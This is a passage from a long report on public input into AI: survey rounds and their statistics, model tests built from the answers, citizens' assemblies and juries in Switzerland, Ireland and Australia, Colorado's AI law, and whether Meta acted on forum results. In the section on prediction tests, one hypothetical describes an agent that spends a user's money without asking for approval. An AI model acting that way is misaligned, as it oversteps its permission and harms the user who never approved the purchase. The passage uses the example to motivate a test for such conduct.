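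The project also claims to find regional patterns in this round. It describes Asian participants' trust in AI companies as high, at 31.9%. Agnew's figure for all participants is 34.6%. Unless trust was much lower in the sixth round than in her data, Asian participants trusted AI companies about as much as everyone else.

### What a repeated question can show, and what can fake a trend

The question about better decisions is a good test of what repetition adds. Agreement was about 38% in the fourth round and 38% in the sixth. The project says in one place that agreement rose slightly with each round and in another that it held steady, which are compatible if the rise was tiny. If both rounds were random samples, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them would be:

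1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62/1,058 + 0.38 × 0.62/1,032) = 0.042

A change of less than 4.2 percentage points could therefore be chance. The project bases its claim of a rise on three rounds, and three results would come out in rising order one time in six even if opinion had not moved. The series is better evidence that opinion was stable than that it rose. A single poll might reflect a recent political scandal or an impressive product launch, but getting nearly the same answer in May and August makes that less likely.

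Readers could easily mistake a change of wording for a trend here. The year-end review reports that 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions than "local elected representatives." Compared with the earlier 38%, this would look like a rise of 20 points. It seems more likely that somebody attached the 58% from the trust question to the wrong statement than that the word "local" made the difference.

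The project's figures for trust in chatbots are also hard to reconcile. One of its articles gives 50% for the third, fourth and sixth rounds combined. If trust was 58% in the fourth, it must have averaged about 46% in the other two. The project does not report such a large swing over a few months. More plausibly, it counted the answers differently for the two figures, for example by leaving people who trusted their chatbot only "somewhat" out of one of them.

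A change in the sample can have the same effect. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey on news, which The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* summarizes, shows how. About 10% of people use chatbots for news each week. Among users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The overall level of trust is then:

0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% = 19.7%

If users made up 30% of the next sample, the result would be 25.1%, a rise of 5.4 points without anyone changing their mind. The Global Dialogues quotas do not cover chatbot use, and in regions with few participants, even the mix of countries can change from round to round. The panels planned for 2026 would help because the same people would answer each time. But panel members who answer questions about AI every two months may start to pay more attention to it than their neighbors do.

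### From answers to tests of AI models

Agnew wants the dialogues to supply the "ground truth" for tests of AI models. The project runs tests on a platform called Weval, where people without technical training can help write the questions and the standards for judging the answers.

For example, to build its test for political bias, the project first brought together about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives in a separate deliberation, where they identified shared principles about truth-seeking and neutrality. The process produced 400 prompts to put to a model and 107 criteria for judging its replies. A prompt might ask whether the minimum wage should rise, and a criterion might require the reply to include the best argument on each side. A judge then scores each reply against the criteria. If the judge is another language model, this step is a weak point, because the project's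 own research found that such judges are fragile and prone to bias.

The project reports over 70% consensus across the political groups on what counts as bias. That figure measures agreement among people, and the review gives no scores for the models. The review does describe a test before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, in which most models gave generic, irrelevant answers to practical civic questions, often even when the prompt included local context. But the project developed that test with Sri Lankan civil society groups, and the review does not connect it to answers from the Global Dialogues.

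The test that uses the dialogue data directly is about prediction. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* explains how it works:

1. The tester describes a group to the model, such as urban American women aged 18 to 25, and gives it some of the group's real answers, such as how many accept emotional bonds with pets.
2. The model predicts how the group answered another question, such as whether emotional bonds with chatbots are acceptable. It must give a percentage for every option.
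3. The tester compares the prediction with the real answers.

Suppose 40% of the group found such bonds acceptable, 30% were neutral and 30% found them unacceptable. A model that predicted 50%, 30% and 20% would have put a tenth of the group in the wrong category. The project describes the framework as a pilot, and its account includes no model's scores.

Other researchers' results are not encouraging. *SocioBench* (2025) tested models on the harder task of predicting individuals' survey answers and reports an accuracy of only 30% to 40%. Toubia (2025) tested "digital twins," models that imitate particular people, and found that their apparently high accuracy was no better than that of generic personas based on demographics alone. Detailed personal information did help the twins capture relative differences between people. The twins did worse on political questions than on social ones, and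 were less accurate for people with less education or income.

The real answers are uncertain for small groups. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so a proportional round would include about 40 Americans, only a few of them urban women under 26. A model could "fail" because those few people were unusual.

A model that correctly predicts people's opinions may not act on them. For example, it could predict that eight in ten people want an agent to ask before spending their money, and then spend it without asking. To test this, someone would have to turn the preference into a criterion, give the agent a purchase to make and check whether it stops for approval. The project says it is building a test of this kind for agents.

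### Whether half an hour counts as deliberation

The project says that its dialogues, unlike ordinary polls, bring out considered judgments after people are exposed to trade-offs and disagreement. But when a reader asked whether the round on agents was a survey, the Collective Intelligence Project replied that it had "surveyed 1000 participants" in a stratified representative sample.

Most of the headline results are better described as survey results than as the product of deliberation. Neither the project's description nor Banks's account mentions balanced briefing materials, a panel of experts or a control group. Participants do see and vote on other people's answers, which might make them reconsider their own. But the project does not publish answers from before and after that exchange, so nobody can tell whether it changed any opinions. The project could test this fairly easily by asking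 the same question at the beginning and end of a session.

How much this matters depends on the question. People don't need a briefing to report how often they turn to a chatbot for comfort. But their views on whether AI agents should face stricter rules than other software might change after they heard about the rules' drawbacks, much as support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell during Taiwan's 2024 poll.

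### Surveys as a source of values for AI

A broader objection would apply even to a survey with a perfect sample. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Surveys Considered Harmful?* that surveys about AI tend to carry Western assumptions in their wording, including Western ideas of ethics. They reviewed 44 papers and ran a pilot survey in six countries. In 38 of the papers, the researchers had not asked participants for feedback on the design. Only six papers had an author from the Global South. Fourteen claimed to have representative samples, but they used the term inconsistently.

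Bad measurement can hide a group's real situation. In a British example from the paper, one survey agency put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another at 6%, while results for the white majority did not differ in this way. The paper also places surveys on the fourth of the eight rungs of Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, where people are consulted but have no part in the decision. Tahaei and colleagues would prefer researchers to write the questions with the communities concerned.

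They name the Collective Intelligence Project among the organizations that use surveys and assume these capture diverse views, citing its earlier work with Anthropic. The criticism also partly applies to the Global Dialogues. Seven languages cannot cover the first languages of 70 countries, and a word such as "conscious" may not mean the same thing in each language. Agnew reports that participants in Arabic-speaking regions categorically rejected AI consciousness, while those in Southern Europe were more open to it. She suggests this may reflect religion or culture, but translation could also have contributed. Open answers help because participants can reject the terms of a question or explain how they understood it, but participants still have no say in which questions are asked.

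Agnew answers critics of quick methods by arguing that slow ones leave the public behind. She writes that people associate public input with "arduous surveys and expensive focus groups" and worry that it will hold back innovation, so it has to be fast, easy and usable in tests of models. According to Banks, a round takes one or two weeks from writing the questions to preliminary results, compared with three to six months for traditional global research. Prolific sells this service and so has an interest in promoting it, but speed is an advantage when companies release new models every few months. A round also reaches people in dozens of countries that have never hosted a Meta forum. Because the data are open, others can use them to study questions that the organizers did not think of. More than 500 people from 30 countries entered the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge*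 and used the data to make research papers, benchmarks and a detective game that teaches children how views of AI differ between cultures.

Each round is quick and has wide reach, so it works well for finding out what people already do with AI and which issues worry them. The results are a weaker justification for a rule about how a model should behave, especially when the rule involves a trade-off that participants first encountered that day. The agents round was a sensible use of the format because it gave the organizers of the Industry-Wide Forum a quick picture of public concerns before they held a longer deliberation.

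## Citizens' assemblies that write their own proposals

Participants in the Global Dialogues can answer in their own words, but the organizers choose the questions. In a citizens' assembly, the members decide which problems matter and write the proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) is the final report of one such assembly, in which 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends in November 2025 discussing AI. The center, part of a federal technical university in Lausanne, organized the assembly with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specializes in such events, designed and ran the sessions.

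### From 7,000 letters to 40 members

The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses, and the organizers sent each person a questionnaire about AI and an invitation to the assembly. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 (2.5% of those contacted) were willing and able to attend all four days.

The organizers chose the 40 members from these volunteers in a weighted draw. They set targets for age, sex, education and political position, then gave each volunteer a chance of selection that would bring the group as close as possible to all the targets. When someone declined, the organizers drew a replacement the same way.

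The survey also covered people who did not volunteer, so the Swiss organizers could show how volunteers differed from other respondents, which Meta could not do with its control group.

| Group | University-level education | On the political right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | From the canton of Vaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 734 respondents | 44.0% | 11.2% | 17.3% |
| 177 willing and available | 49.2% | 6.8% | 26.6% |
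| 40 members | 37.5% | 8.1% | 22.5% |

The draw more than corrected the excess of graduates and partly corrected the shortage of people on the right. A few refusals noticeably change the makeup of such a small group. The 8.1% on the right were three people, and eight of the 40 members came from Jura, one of the smallest cantons.

The published comparison covers background and politics, but not opinions about AI. The organizers could easily add these, since every member had filled in the questionnaire. The 734 respondents were also partly self-selected. The center suspects that the technical subject discouraged people who felt they knew too little.

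### Two weekends of hearings and drafting

On the first day, the members agreed on rules for their discussions, heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the center, and talked with two members of the national parliament. On the second day, they heard more expert talks, then split into small groups to propose problems for the assembly to tackle. They then held a preference vote and ended the weekend with eight clusters of issues.

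Two weeks later the members cut the eight issues to five, partly by merging them. Five groups then took one issue each and wrote one or two objectives for it. On the last day the members drafted proposals, debated them together and settled some disagreements by vote. They watched the edits on a large screen so they could object if one changed what they had agreed.

Organizers who leave the wording to participants can still influence it by choosing the speakers. Salathé spoke on both days of the first weekend, and his introduction covered Swiss AI initiatives. In one of the final proposals, members call for lasting funding for AI research and name EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to build, among their examples. In the exit survey, members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11 on average, but people cannot easily notice when a speaker has been left out. However, 57%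 of survey respondents already had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, so the members might have wanted to fund universities whoever had hosted the assembly.

### A label for human work

Members proposed a label that organizers probably would not have put on a list of options. In the survey, 77% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about telling real information from AI-generated content. The usual remedy is to label AI-generated content, which about nine in ten participants in Taiwan's 2024 poll supported.

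The Swiss members made the problem one of their five issues and wrote that the task was to "distinguish what comes from humans from what comes from AI." Their first objective was to "label human creation." The final proposal calls for a label guaranteeing a work's origin, with proof that a human made it and a tamper-proof digital signature. They suggested the name "Swiss valid ®." A companion proposal asks the federal government to recognize the label and support its use in Switzerland and abroad.

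Labeling human work has an advantage over labeling fakes, because human authors have every reason to keep their labels, while people who make fakes have every reason to remove theirs. But a digital signature shows only who signed a file and whether it has changed since, not whether the signer wrote the text or copied it from a chatbot. The proposal also leaves open how much AI help an author may have before losing the label.

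The report gives no vote count for any proposal, so a reader cannot tell whether the label had nearly unanimous support or a narrow majority. The members approved only the French wording, which matters to anyone relying on a particular verb in the English translation.

### Who would have to act

The assembly divided its proposals into those for society and those for policymakers. The report gives a total of 20, two of each kind for every issue, but lists 19, because it includes only one proposal for society on responsible practices. This table sorts the 19 by who would have to do most of the work.

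| Who would have to act | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The state | 11 | Create a federal AI office; tax providers whose AI causes lasting job losses; set up an independent body to audit ethical compliance |
| Employers, professional organizations and unions | 2 | Adapt training to changes at work; set aside funds to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI |
| Schools, together with media and associations | 2 | Teach people of all ages about data protection, scams and dependency |
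| AI developers | 1 | Let authors refuse to have AI use or modify their work |
| Others, or nobody in particular | 3 | Strengthen research; hold local events; create the label for human work |

A developer will find little here about how a model should behave. The closest guidance is in the preamble, which is based on members' closing remarks. Members did not want AI to make decisions in their place and called for limits on AI systems' ability to decide autonomously. They also urged people not to humanize AI. For a company building agents, the demand that AI not decide in people's place is stricter than the final approval that participants in the Industry-Wide Forum discussed, but it does not define "decision" and is not among the approved proposals.

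EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, a short announcement from the organizers, describes the proposals as "centered on privacy protection, transparency, and meaningful human control." This fits the preamble and the survey, but data protection appears in the proposals mainly as a subject for courses, and no proposal requires human control over an AI system's decisions.

### Health care juries in Ireland and Australia

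A citizens' jury is a small citizens' assembly, usually with a narrower question. In Ireland, IPPOSI, a platform that brings together patient organizations, scientists and industry, held one on AI in health care from September to December 2024. RTÉ reported that any adult living in Ireland could apply, whereas the Swiss organizers began with a random mailing. *IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) reports that 371 people completed detailed applications, and an independent process selected 24 of them at random to match census data.

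The jurors heard experts in six online sessions and then met for a weekend, where they finished 19 recommendations. They finished another six online in December. For each one, jurors chose among "love it," "like it," "live with it," "lament it" and "loathe it." A recommendation passed if at least 80% of the jurors, meaning 20 of the 24, chose one of the first three. This is a good way to find proposals that few people would fight, but a recommendation could pass even if all 24 jurors chose "live with it." The 80% threshold is therefore not comparable to the share of Meta's participants who supported a proposal.

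The jurors' main recommendation was a statutory regulator for AI in health care. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports that the regulator would license AI systems, monitor them and impose penalties. A separate commissioner would handle complaints and inform the public. The jurors also wanted plans for what hospitals should do when an AI system fails. *Citizens' jury calls for statutory regulator to oversee use of AI* (McCurry, 2025) notes that they asked for more funding and training to support the technology's rollout. They wrote to the ministers for health and enterprise in February 2025, when a government response was still pending.

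An earlier jury in Australia has a more detailed published record of its method and disagreements. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers invited 6,000 random households and received 109 eligible replies (1.8%), from which they recruited 30 jurors. The jurors spent 15 days learning and asking questions online in early 2023, then three days together in Sydney. They drafted recommendations in small groups, revised them after feedback from the whole jury, and kept those that at least 24 jurors supported.

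The jurors made 15 recommendations, beginning with a national charter for AI in health care and an independent body to oversee it. The 28 jurors present at the end were unanimous on all but two. One juror objected to requiring diverse training data, because a specialized dataset might serve patients from a minority group better. Percentages alone would have shown only one vote against. From the reason, a developer can see that the juror shared the others' aim of fair treatment, and that a system built for one group of patients might need an exception.

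Many of the Australian jury's recommendations cover AI in health care generally, although its question and the four case studies jurors considered were about detecting and diagnosing disease. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that other cases might have led to other judgments, and that jurors had limited time to work on the wording. A recommendation about "health care AI" from this jury is therefore stronger evidence about a system that reads scans than about a chatbot that comforts patients.

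### Colorado's AI law and the poll about it

In October 2025, Stanford instead held a deliberative poll on an existing law, the Colorado AI Act of 2024. The Act covered algorithms that help decide who gets a job, loan, home or medical treatment, rather than generative AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated, with control groups of 273 and 67. They discussed AI in work, health care and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of developers and of deployers, the businesses that use the systems. This overview leaves levels of support to a separate final report.

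The control groups allow Stanford to calculate a difference in differences, but the Colorado groups are too small to detect moderate effects. If half of each group supported a proposal, the 95% margin of error for a gap between Colorado's participants and controls would be:

1.96 × √(0.25/52 + 0.25/67) = 0.18

A gap of less than 18 percentage points could therefore be due to chance. For the national groups, the threshold is about nine points, so the poll is least precise about the people who would have lived under the Act.

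The Act's future was already uncertain when the participants met. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis had signed it with "reservations," and in August 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. Polis then convened a group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate changes. In April 2026 Musk's company xAI challenged the Act in federal court, and the Justice Department supported the challenge. A judge barred enforcement on 27 April, at the joint request of xAI and the state's attorney general. According to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*, Polis signed a replacement on 14 May that reflected the negotiating group's recommendations, so the Act that participants had discussed never took effect.

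| | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No such duty |
| Impact assessment | Every year | Not required |
| Notice before a decision | Required, with the system's purpose and the right to opt out of profiling | Required, but a prominent public posting is enough |

Colorado's replacement law requires a business to explain an adverse outcome to the consumer within 30 days, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). The consumer can then ask for human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable." Colorado adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the law, and the attorney general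 cannot enforce it until 14 days after a ruling on that request. Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That’s Not Enough* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override even this narrower law.

Anyone who wants to use the poll now has to match each answer to a provision. Opinions about impact assessments no longer apply to Colorado's law, but could help another state considering such a rule. Support for notice is more relevant to the law, but a participant who imagined a letter about his or her own loan application did not necessarily endorse a posting on a website. The Swiss proposals cannot become outdated in this way because they were never tied to a bill. But they also lack a bill's detail, so a legislator who likes the idea of a federal AI office still has to work out its powers, budget and staff.

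### What a group gains and loses by writing its own proposals

The main advantage of letting members write their own proposals is that they set the agenda. About 68% of the Swiss survey's respondents put protecting personal data among their top two priorities for AI policy, while about 17% chose preventing unemployment. A pollster who used these results to choose topics might have left out work, but the assembly devoted four of its 19 proposals to it. Another proposal was to increase funding for sports clubs, theaters and other activities that bring people together. Members evidently saw the loss of human contact as a problem for AI policy, though few questionnaires about AI would include it.

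Without a control group, however, nobody can tell why the priorities differed. Hearing the experts may have changed members' minds, or the 40 may have started out with different concerns from the 734. The same doubt applies to the exit survey, in which members on average reported a more favorable view of AI than before.

A small panel may also miss some groups' concerns. If a group makes up 5% of the population and the organizers do not select for it, a random panel of 40 has about a 13% chance of including none of its members, and a panel of 24 has about a 29% chance. Blind people, for example, might have strong views on AI glasses that other panelists would not think to raise.

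Assemblies are hard to compare because each one writes its proposals in its own terms. The Irish jurors wanted a regulator, the Australians a charter and an independent body, and the Swiss a federal office and an independent auditor. All three panels seem to have wanted public oversight of AI by someone other than the companies. But only the Irish jurors clearly requested a regulator with the power to fine, so the three proposals should not be counted together as support for one. None of the proposals included a cost estimate, and members can agree on a new public body more easily when they do not have to say what the government should cut to pay for it.

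Repeated assemblies would reduce some of these weaknesses, since a later panel could revise a vague or outdated proposal. The Swiss members' first proposal lists further citizens' assemblies among the ways to guide a national AI strategy and check that the government carries it out. Organizers could also put an assembly's proposals, such as the label for human work, to a larger sample in a deliberative poll. This would show how many people still support them after hearing their drawbacks.

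## Checking whether companies acted on the results

A company can act on a forum's results without waiting for a government, but its follow-through is often harder to check. The company makes its decisions internally, so outsiders see only the finished product and what the company says about it.

Checking whether the sponsor acted on a recommendation is still useful to a developer who wants to reuse it. They can see in the product how an adopted recommendation worked in practice, and if the sponsor dropped it, the reason may be an obstacle they will also face.

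### How to trace a recommendation into a product

A check starts with the exact wording of the company's own claim, because "played a direct role" is much stronger than "informed our approach." It then needs the product change and its date, which has to be later than the forum. Finally, it needs evidence that the forum made a difference, such as a document showing that the company had planned something else.

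This last step is the hardest, because companies also add features to match a competitor, obey a law or make money. A recommendation that would lose the company users or revenue is therefore a better test than one it had good reason to follow anyway.

When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights to their constitution, and that the principle came from its project with the Collective Intelligence Project. An outsider can therefore identify the product, the date and the change. But the evidence that the project led to the change is still Anthropic's own statement, which covers only one principle.

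### The mute tool

Meta's most specific claim, made on its main page about the forums, is that the 2022 metaverse forum "played a direct role" in its decision to offer a tool called mute assist to creators on Horizon, its virtual reality platform. The tool automatically detects speech in public worlds.

The page doesn't list a date for the tool or which of the 56 proposals led to it. The tool also only partly matches the forum's topic. Participants focused on members-only spaces, while mute assist is for public ones. Meta added it to a catalog of tools for creators, which suggests that each creator decides whether to use it. Participants had been asked how far platform owners must act against bullying, and an optional tool leaves much of that work to others.

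Still, the claim is plausible. Participants supported more monitoring, the tool is a modest step in that direction, and Meta would gain little by inventing such a minor success. To confirm the claim, a reader could look for the tool's release date and a proposal about automatic detection.

### Notifications, memory and a neutral default

Meta makes broader claims about the October 2023 forum. It says the results helped shape some of its "most foundational choices" in designing generative AI products, and gives several examples.

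One is user notifications, which Meta says the forum guided. Meta doesn't name a notification or say when one appeared. No single frequency of notice had majority support in any country, so almost any notice would fit the results. The European Union's AI Act also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, so Meta would have needed some notice there anyway.

Another example is memory. Stanford published the forum's results in April 2024, and Meta announced in January 2025 that its assistant would remember details from conversations and let users delete them. The results could have influenced Meta, and the design matches the version of memory that participants liked best. But OpenAI had begun testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, and also let users delete what it remembered. Memory makes an assistant more useful, so Meta would probably have added it without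 a forum. The forum may have strengthened the case for user controls, but showing this would require evidence that Meta had considered memory without them.

Meta also oversimplified the finding in its 2024 summary, where it says the deliberations increased agreement with using past conversations as long as people are informed. Support rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. Spain was the only country where participants' ratings rose significantly more than the control group's.

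As its third example, Meta says the forum helped a team of design and product experts choose a more neutral experience as the default for AI agents. This is the best of the three accounts because it identifies who used the results and for what decision. The choice also fits the results, since majorities in all four countries favored chatbots that are predictable and inoffensive by default. But Meta doesn't say whether "neutral" refers to a chatbot's tone, its politics or its lack of a personality.

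There is even less evidence that Meta acted on the results of the 2024 forum. Meta's page on that forum, updated in March 2026, reports findings but names no product change. Meta's *Human rights report* for 2024 claims that the findings "informed our approach to user controls and personalized experiences," but then lists the findings instead of the changes. The same page describes a pilot in which Meta asked the public what makes an AI model culturally relevant, so that it could release the answers as data for developers. This would suit participants' preference for cultural tailoring, but Meta presents the pilot as a separate effort.

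### Using AI conversations to choose advertisements

A company's later conduct can also be compared with what participants said, whether or not the company claims a connection. On 1 October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the content and advertisements they see. The change took effect on 16 December. Meta notified users in advance, but those who kept using the AI features could not opt out. Meta said it would not use conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics to target advertisements. At first the change did not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, so of the four countries in the 2023 forum, it affected only Brazil and the United States.

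None of the forum's proposals mentioned advertising. Majorities accepted the use of past conversations if the user knows, but the proposal gave the purpose as "the best user experience." Meta could argue that relevant advertisements are part of a good experience. Participants were more likely thinking of better answers from the chatbot, and a company should not treat their approval as covering a purpose they were not asked about.

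The proposals on online activity are also relevant, though they concern data entering the chatbot from a person's activity elsewhere, not data leaving it. Americans were far more willing to accept this with the user's permission than without it, so they would probably want a say over data leaving the chatbot too. The inference is weaker for Brazil, where a clear majority supported the practice even when the proposal did not mention permission.

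Other answers suggest caution in both countries. After deliberation, 72.8% of American participants and 65.8% of Brazilian participants agreed that chatbots raise privacy and data security concerns because users have to give them personal information. When the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked participants for their message to technology companies, they put privacy and data security first and wanted openness about how companies use data. The 2024 participants' preference for active choices about memory is consistent with this caution, although they lived in five other countries.

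Meta therefore notified users, as participants had clearly required for the use of past conversations, but it did not ask permission. Any claim about whether participants would have required permission for advertising is an inference from related questions, and a developer who cites the forum on this point should say so.

### Romantic conversations with chatbots

The forum discussed romance much more directly. A reporter for Democracy Technologies watched one small group discuss whether informed users should be able to use chatbots however they like, "including romantic relationships." The first speaker had no objection and mentioned *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with a voice assistant. The next found the idea creepy but said it might do less harm than prostitution.

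In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document on what its chatbots could say had permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages mistaken and said it had removed them. Branch and Beller (2026), who work for the advocacy group Public Citizen, write in *Expert Predictions on What’s at Stake in AI Policy in 2026* that executives had "signed off" on the rule. Reuters also reported that the rules still allowed romantic role-play with adults.

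The forum's question covers adults, and a company that permits romantic role-play goes against the large majorities who wanted chatbots to offer only friendly companionship. But opposition was weaker when the proposal was about users' freedom. In the United States, 42.6% opposed letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots and 36.6% supported it. Germany was the only country where a majority (50.5%) was opposed.

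YouGov recruited only adults for the forum, and no proposal mentioned minors. The results still very strongly suggest that participants would have opposed chatbots being romantic with children. People who didn't want chatbots to be romantic with users in general are very unlikely to have made an exception for children, and many of those who accepted romance were probably thinking of adults.

However, majorities accepted companions that respond to feelings as long as the user knows, so the results give no reason to object to a companion for that alone.

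Meta has said little about the forum's results on romance. Its 2024 summary lists the majority for humanlike chatbots among the key findings but leaves out romance, and its page on how the forum influenced products doesn't mention romance either. That page says that participants stressed the needs of vulnerable users and that this informed Meta's product strategy, which is hard to reconcile with the rule on children. The people who wrote the rule may never have seen the forum's results.

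Alice Siu, whose lab runs the forums with Meta, draws a similar lesson in *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025). She calls the reporting a "stark reminder" that small groups often set the rules for AI behind closed doors. She defends the forums as a better way to make such decisions, but concludes that voluntary experiments "aren't enough" and wants policymakers to give companies incentives to deliberate with the public.

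### The other companies in the 2025 forum

Six companies took part in the Industry-Wide Forum on agents, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab quotes executives from two of them in its announcement of the results. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, says the results underscore the importance of Cohere's "key focus areas" of security, privacy and safeguards. Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, says the forum reinforces how companies and researchers can work together. Both present the results as support for what their companies were already doing. The announcement includes no statement from Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash or Microsoft.

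Neither this announcement nor the page that Meta updated in March 2026 mentions a product change at any of the six companies. Four months is a short time to make one, so the lack of any mention may not mean much yet.

Even a visible change would be difficult to credit to the forum. If PayPal released an agent that asks for approval before it pays, this would match what participants wanted, but a payments company has other reasons to ask, since unauthorized payments lead to disputes and refunds. A change that the company had no such reason to make would be stronger evidence of the forum's influence. For example, DoorDash might have planned for its agent to infer customers' dietary customs from past orders, then let the agent ask them instead.

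### The case against forums that companies commission

In *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, Malkin and Alnemr (2024) examine what projects by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were for, how their deliberation worked and what came of them. These questions are worth keeping apart because a forum can be carefully designed and still have a narrow purpose or no outcome.

The first objection is that the sponsor decides what people discuss. For the 2023 forum, Meta chose the four countries, all of which had many Meta users, and its generative AI and governance teams set the topics with Stanford. Canning Malkin told Democracy Technologies that governments also fit deliberation to their political needs, so "a ceiling has been set" before anyone selects the experts and participants.

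The two controversies of 2025 show the effect of such a ceiling. None of the agenda's 38 proposals covered children or advertising, which provides most of Meta's revenue. This doesn't show that Meta avoided the subjects, since its own chatbots were only weeks old at the time and a forum on general principles cannot cover everything. But whatever the motive, nobody can now cite a direct answer from participants on either subject.

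The second objection is that the company has no obligation to respond to participants. Governments that commission a deliberation usually agree beforehand to consider the recommendations, and voters can punish them if they don't. Meta made no agreement about follow-up before the 2023 forum, and Democracy Technologies found that some participants were unsure why it was consulting them or what would happen to the results. Before the event, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, had promised in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* only that the forum would "inform future product and policy considerations," a promise a company can keep by reading the results.

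Third, the company gains publicity whatever it does next. In its human rights report, Meta presents the 2024 forum as evidence that it gives people outside the company "a greater say" in its decisions, but cites no decision that changed. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that any system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. Meta's forums do best on representativeness and worst on accountability.

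### The replies, and which promises were kept

Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights in 2023, called doubts about whether Meta would follow up "a fair question" and said the company's commitment was "very real." Meta and Stanford have since made more specific promises. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced several of them in 2025, after what it called important feedback from stakeholders.

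| Promise | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the findings of the 2023 forum | 2023 | Kept: Stanford published a full report in April 2024 |
| Hold another forum on generative AI in other regions | 2024 | Kept: the October 2024 forum covered five new countries |
| Report how Meta uses the results, with updates through the year | 2025 | Partly kept: undated examples for the 2022 and 2023 forums, findings alone for 2024 and 2025 |
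| Call participants from every forum since 2022 to explain Meta's response | 2025 | Unconfirmed: Meta's forum pages do not mention any calls |
| Support independent researchers and hold an academic conference | 2025 | Unconfirmed: Meta's forum pages do not mention either |

Meta and Stanford have kept their promises to publish results and hold more forums. The promises that would show what Meta did with the results have either been only partly kept or not been confirmed as kept.

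Publication is still valuable, because readers can compare Meta's summary with the results only if they have the full tables. Stanford released these, including findings that Meta left out. Independent researchers could question the method as well as the summary. *Understanding Participation in Deliberative Polling*, a conference paper by Ciesla on the 2023 forum, isn't independent, because Ciesla also contributed to Stanford's report.

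Outside reviewers vetted the briefing materials for the Industry-Wide Forum. They included the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, and academics from two Indian institutions. Some also answered participants' questions as experts. Outside review is a good safeguard against one-sided briefings, but it would not help with a subject that the organizers had left out.

Having six sponsors also makes it harder for any one company to steer the agenda toward its own product. But all six could benefit if people hand more tasks to agents, so they may overlook some of the same problems. Having several sponsors can also make each company less likely to act on the results, because it can leave the response to the others.

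Landemore proposes an assembly independent of both companies and governments. The sponsor would then no longer set the agenda, but the assembly would still need a way to make companies respond. Democracy Technologies suggests that Meta could commit to a specific response before a forum begins, without giving participants full control over the decision.

Meta already accepts stronger obligations toward its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its decisions about posts and accounts. Meta has pledged to carry out the board's rulings on individual cases unless doing so would break the law. The board's broader recommendations are not binding, and Meta drew criticism for rejecting a recommendation to suspend the account of Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia. But outsiders could see both the recommendation and Meta's refusal.

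Meta's human rights report describes in more detail how the company followed up on one of the board's recommendations, which was to evaluate how quickly and effectively it responds to content reported by its Trusted Partners, a network of civil society groups. According to the report, Meta did this and response times improved substantially. The report doesn't show how much faster the responses became, because its figures only count reported items, which rose from over 11,800 in the second quarter of 2022 to over 49,200 two years later. Readers can still match this recommendation to an action, which they can't do using the report's page on the Community Forums.

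Meta could promise to answer by a fixed date every forum proposal that wins a majority, and to give its reasons when it declines one. Under such a rule, it would have had to say in 2024 whether it would limit its chatbots to friendly companionship.

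## Comparing the records and what can be reused from them

A developer who reads a forum's results years later can't ask the participants what they meant. They can only consult the questions, answers, reasons, transcripts, briefing materials and data that the organizers kept. Meta said it was sharing its 2023 results so that "more companies, researchers and governments can benefit." How much they can benefit depends on which of these records are public.

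### What a later reader needs

Exact wording matters most, because a short phrase can change what people agreed to. Under the 2023 proposals on memory, chatbots may use past conversations if the user is "informed," which an accompanying note defined as "somehow reminding or notifying" users that the chatbot works in a particular way. Participants therefore approved of giving notice, and a developer who paraphrases this as consent would misreport their view. Readers also need the other options participants were shown and the trade-offs listed with them, since support for a safeguard means less if nobody mentioned its drawbacks.

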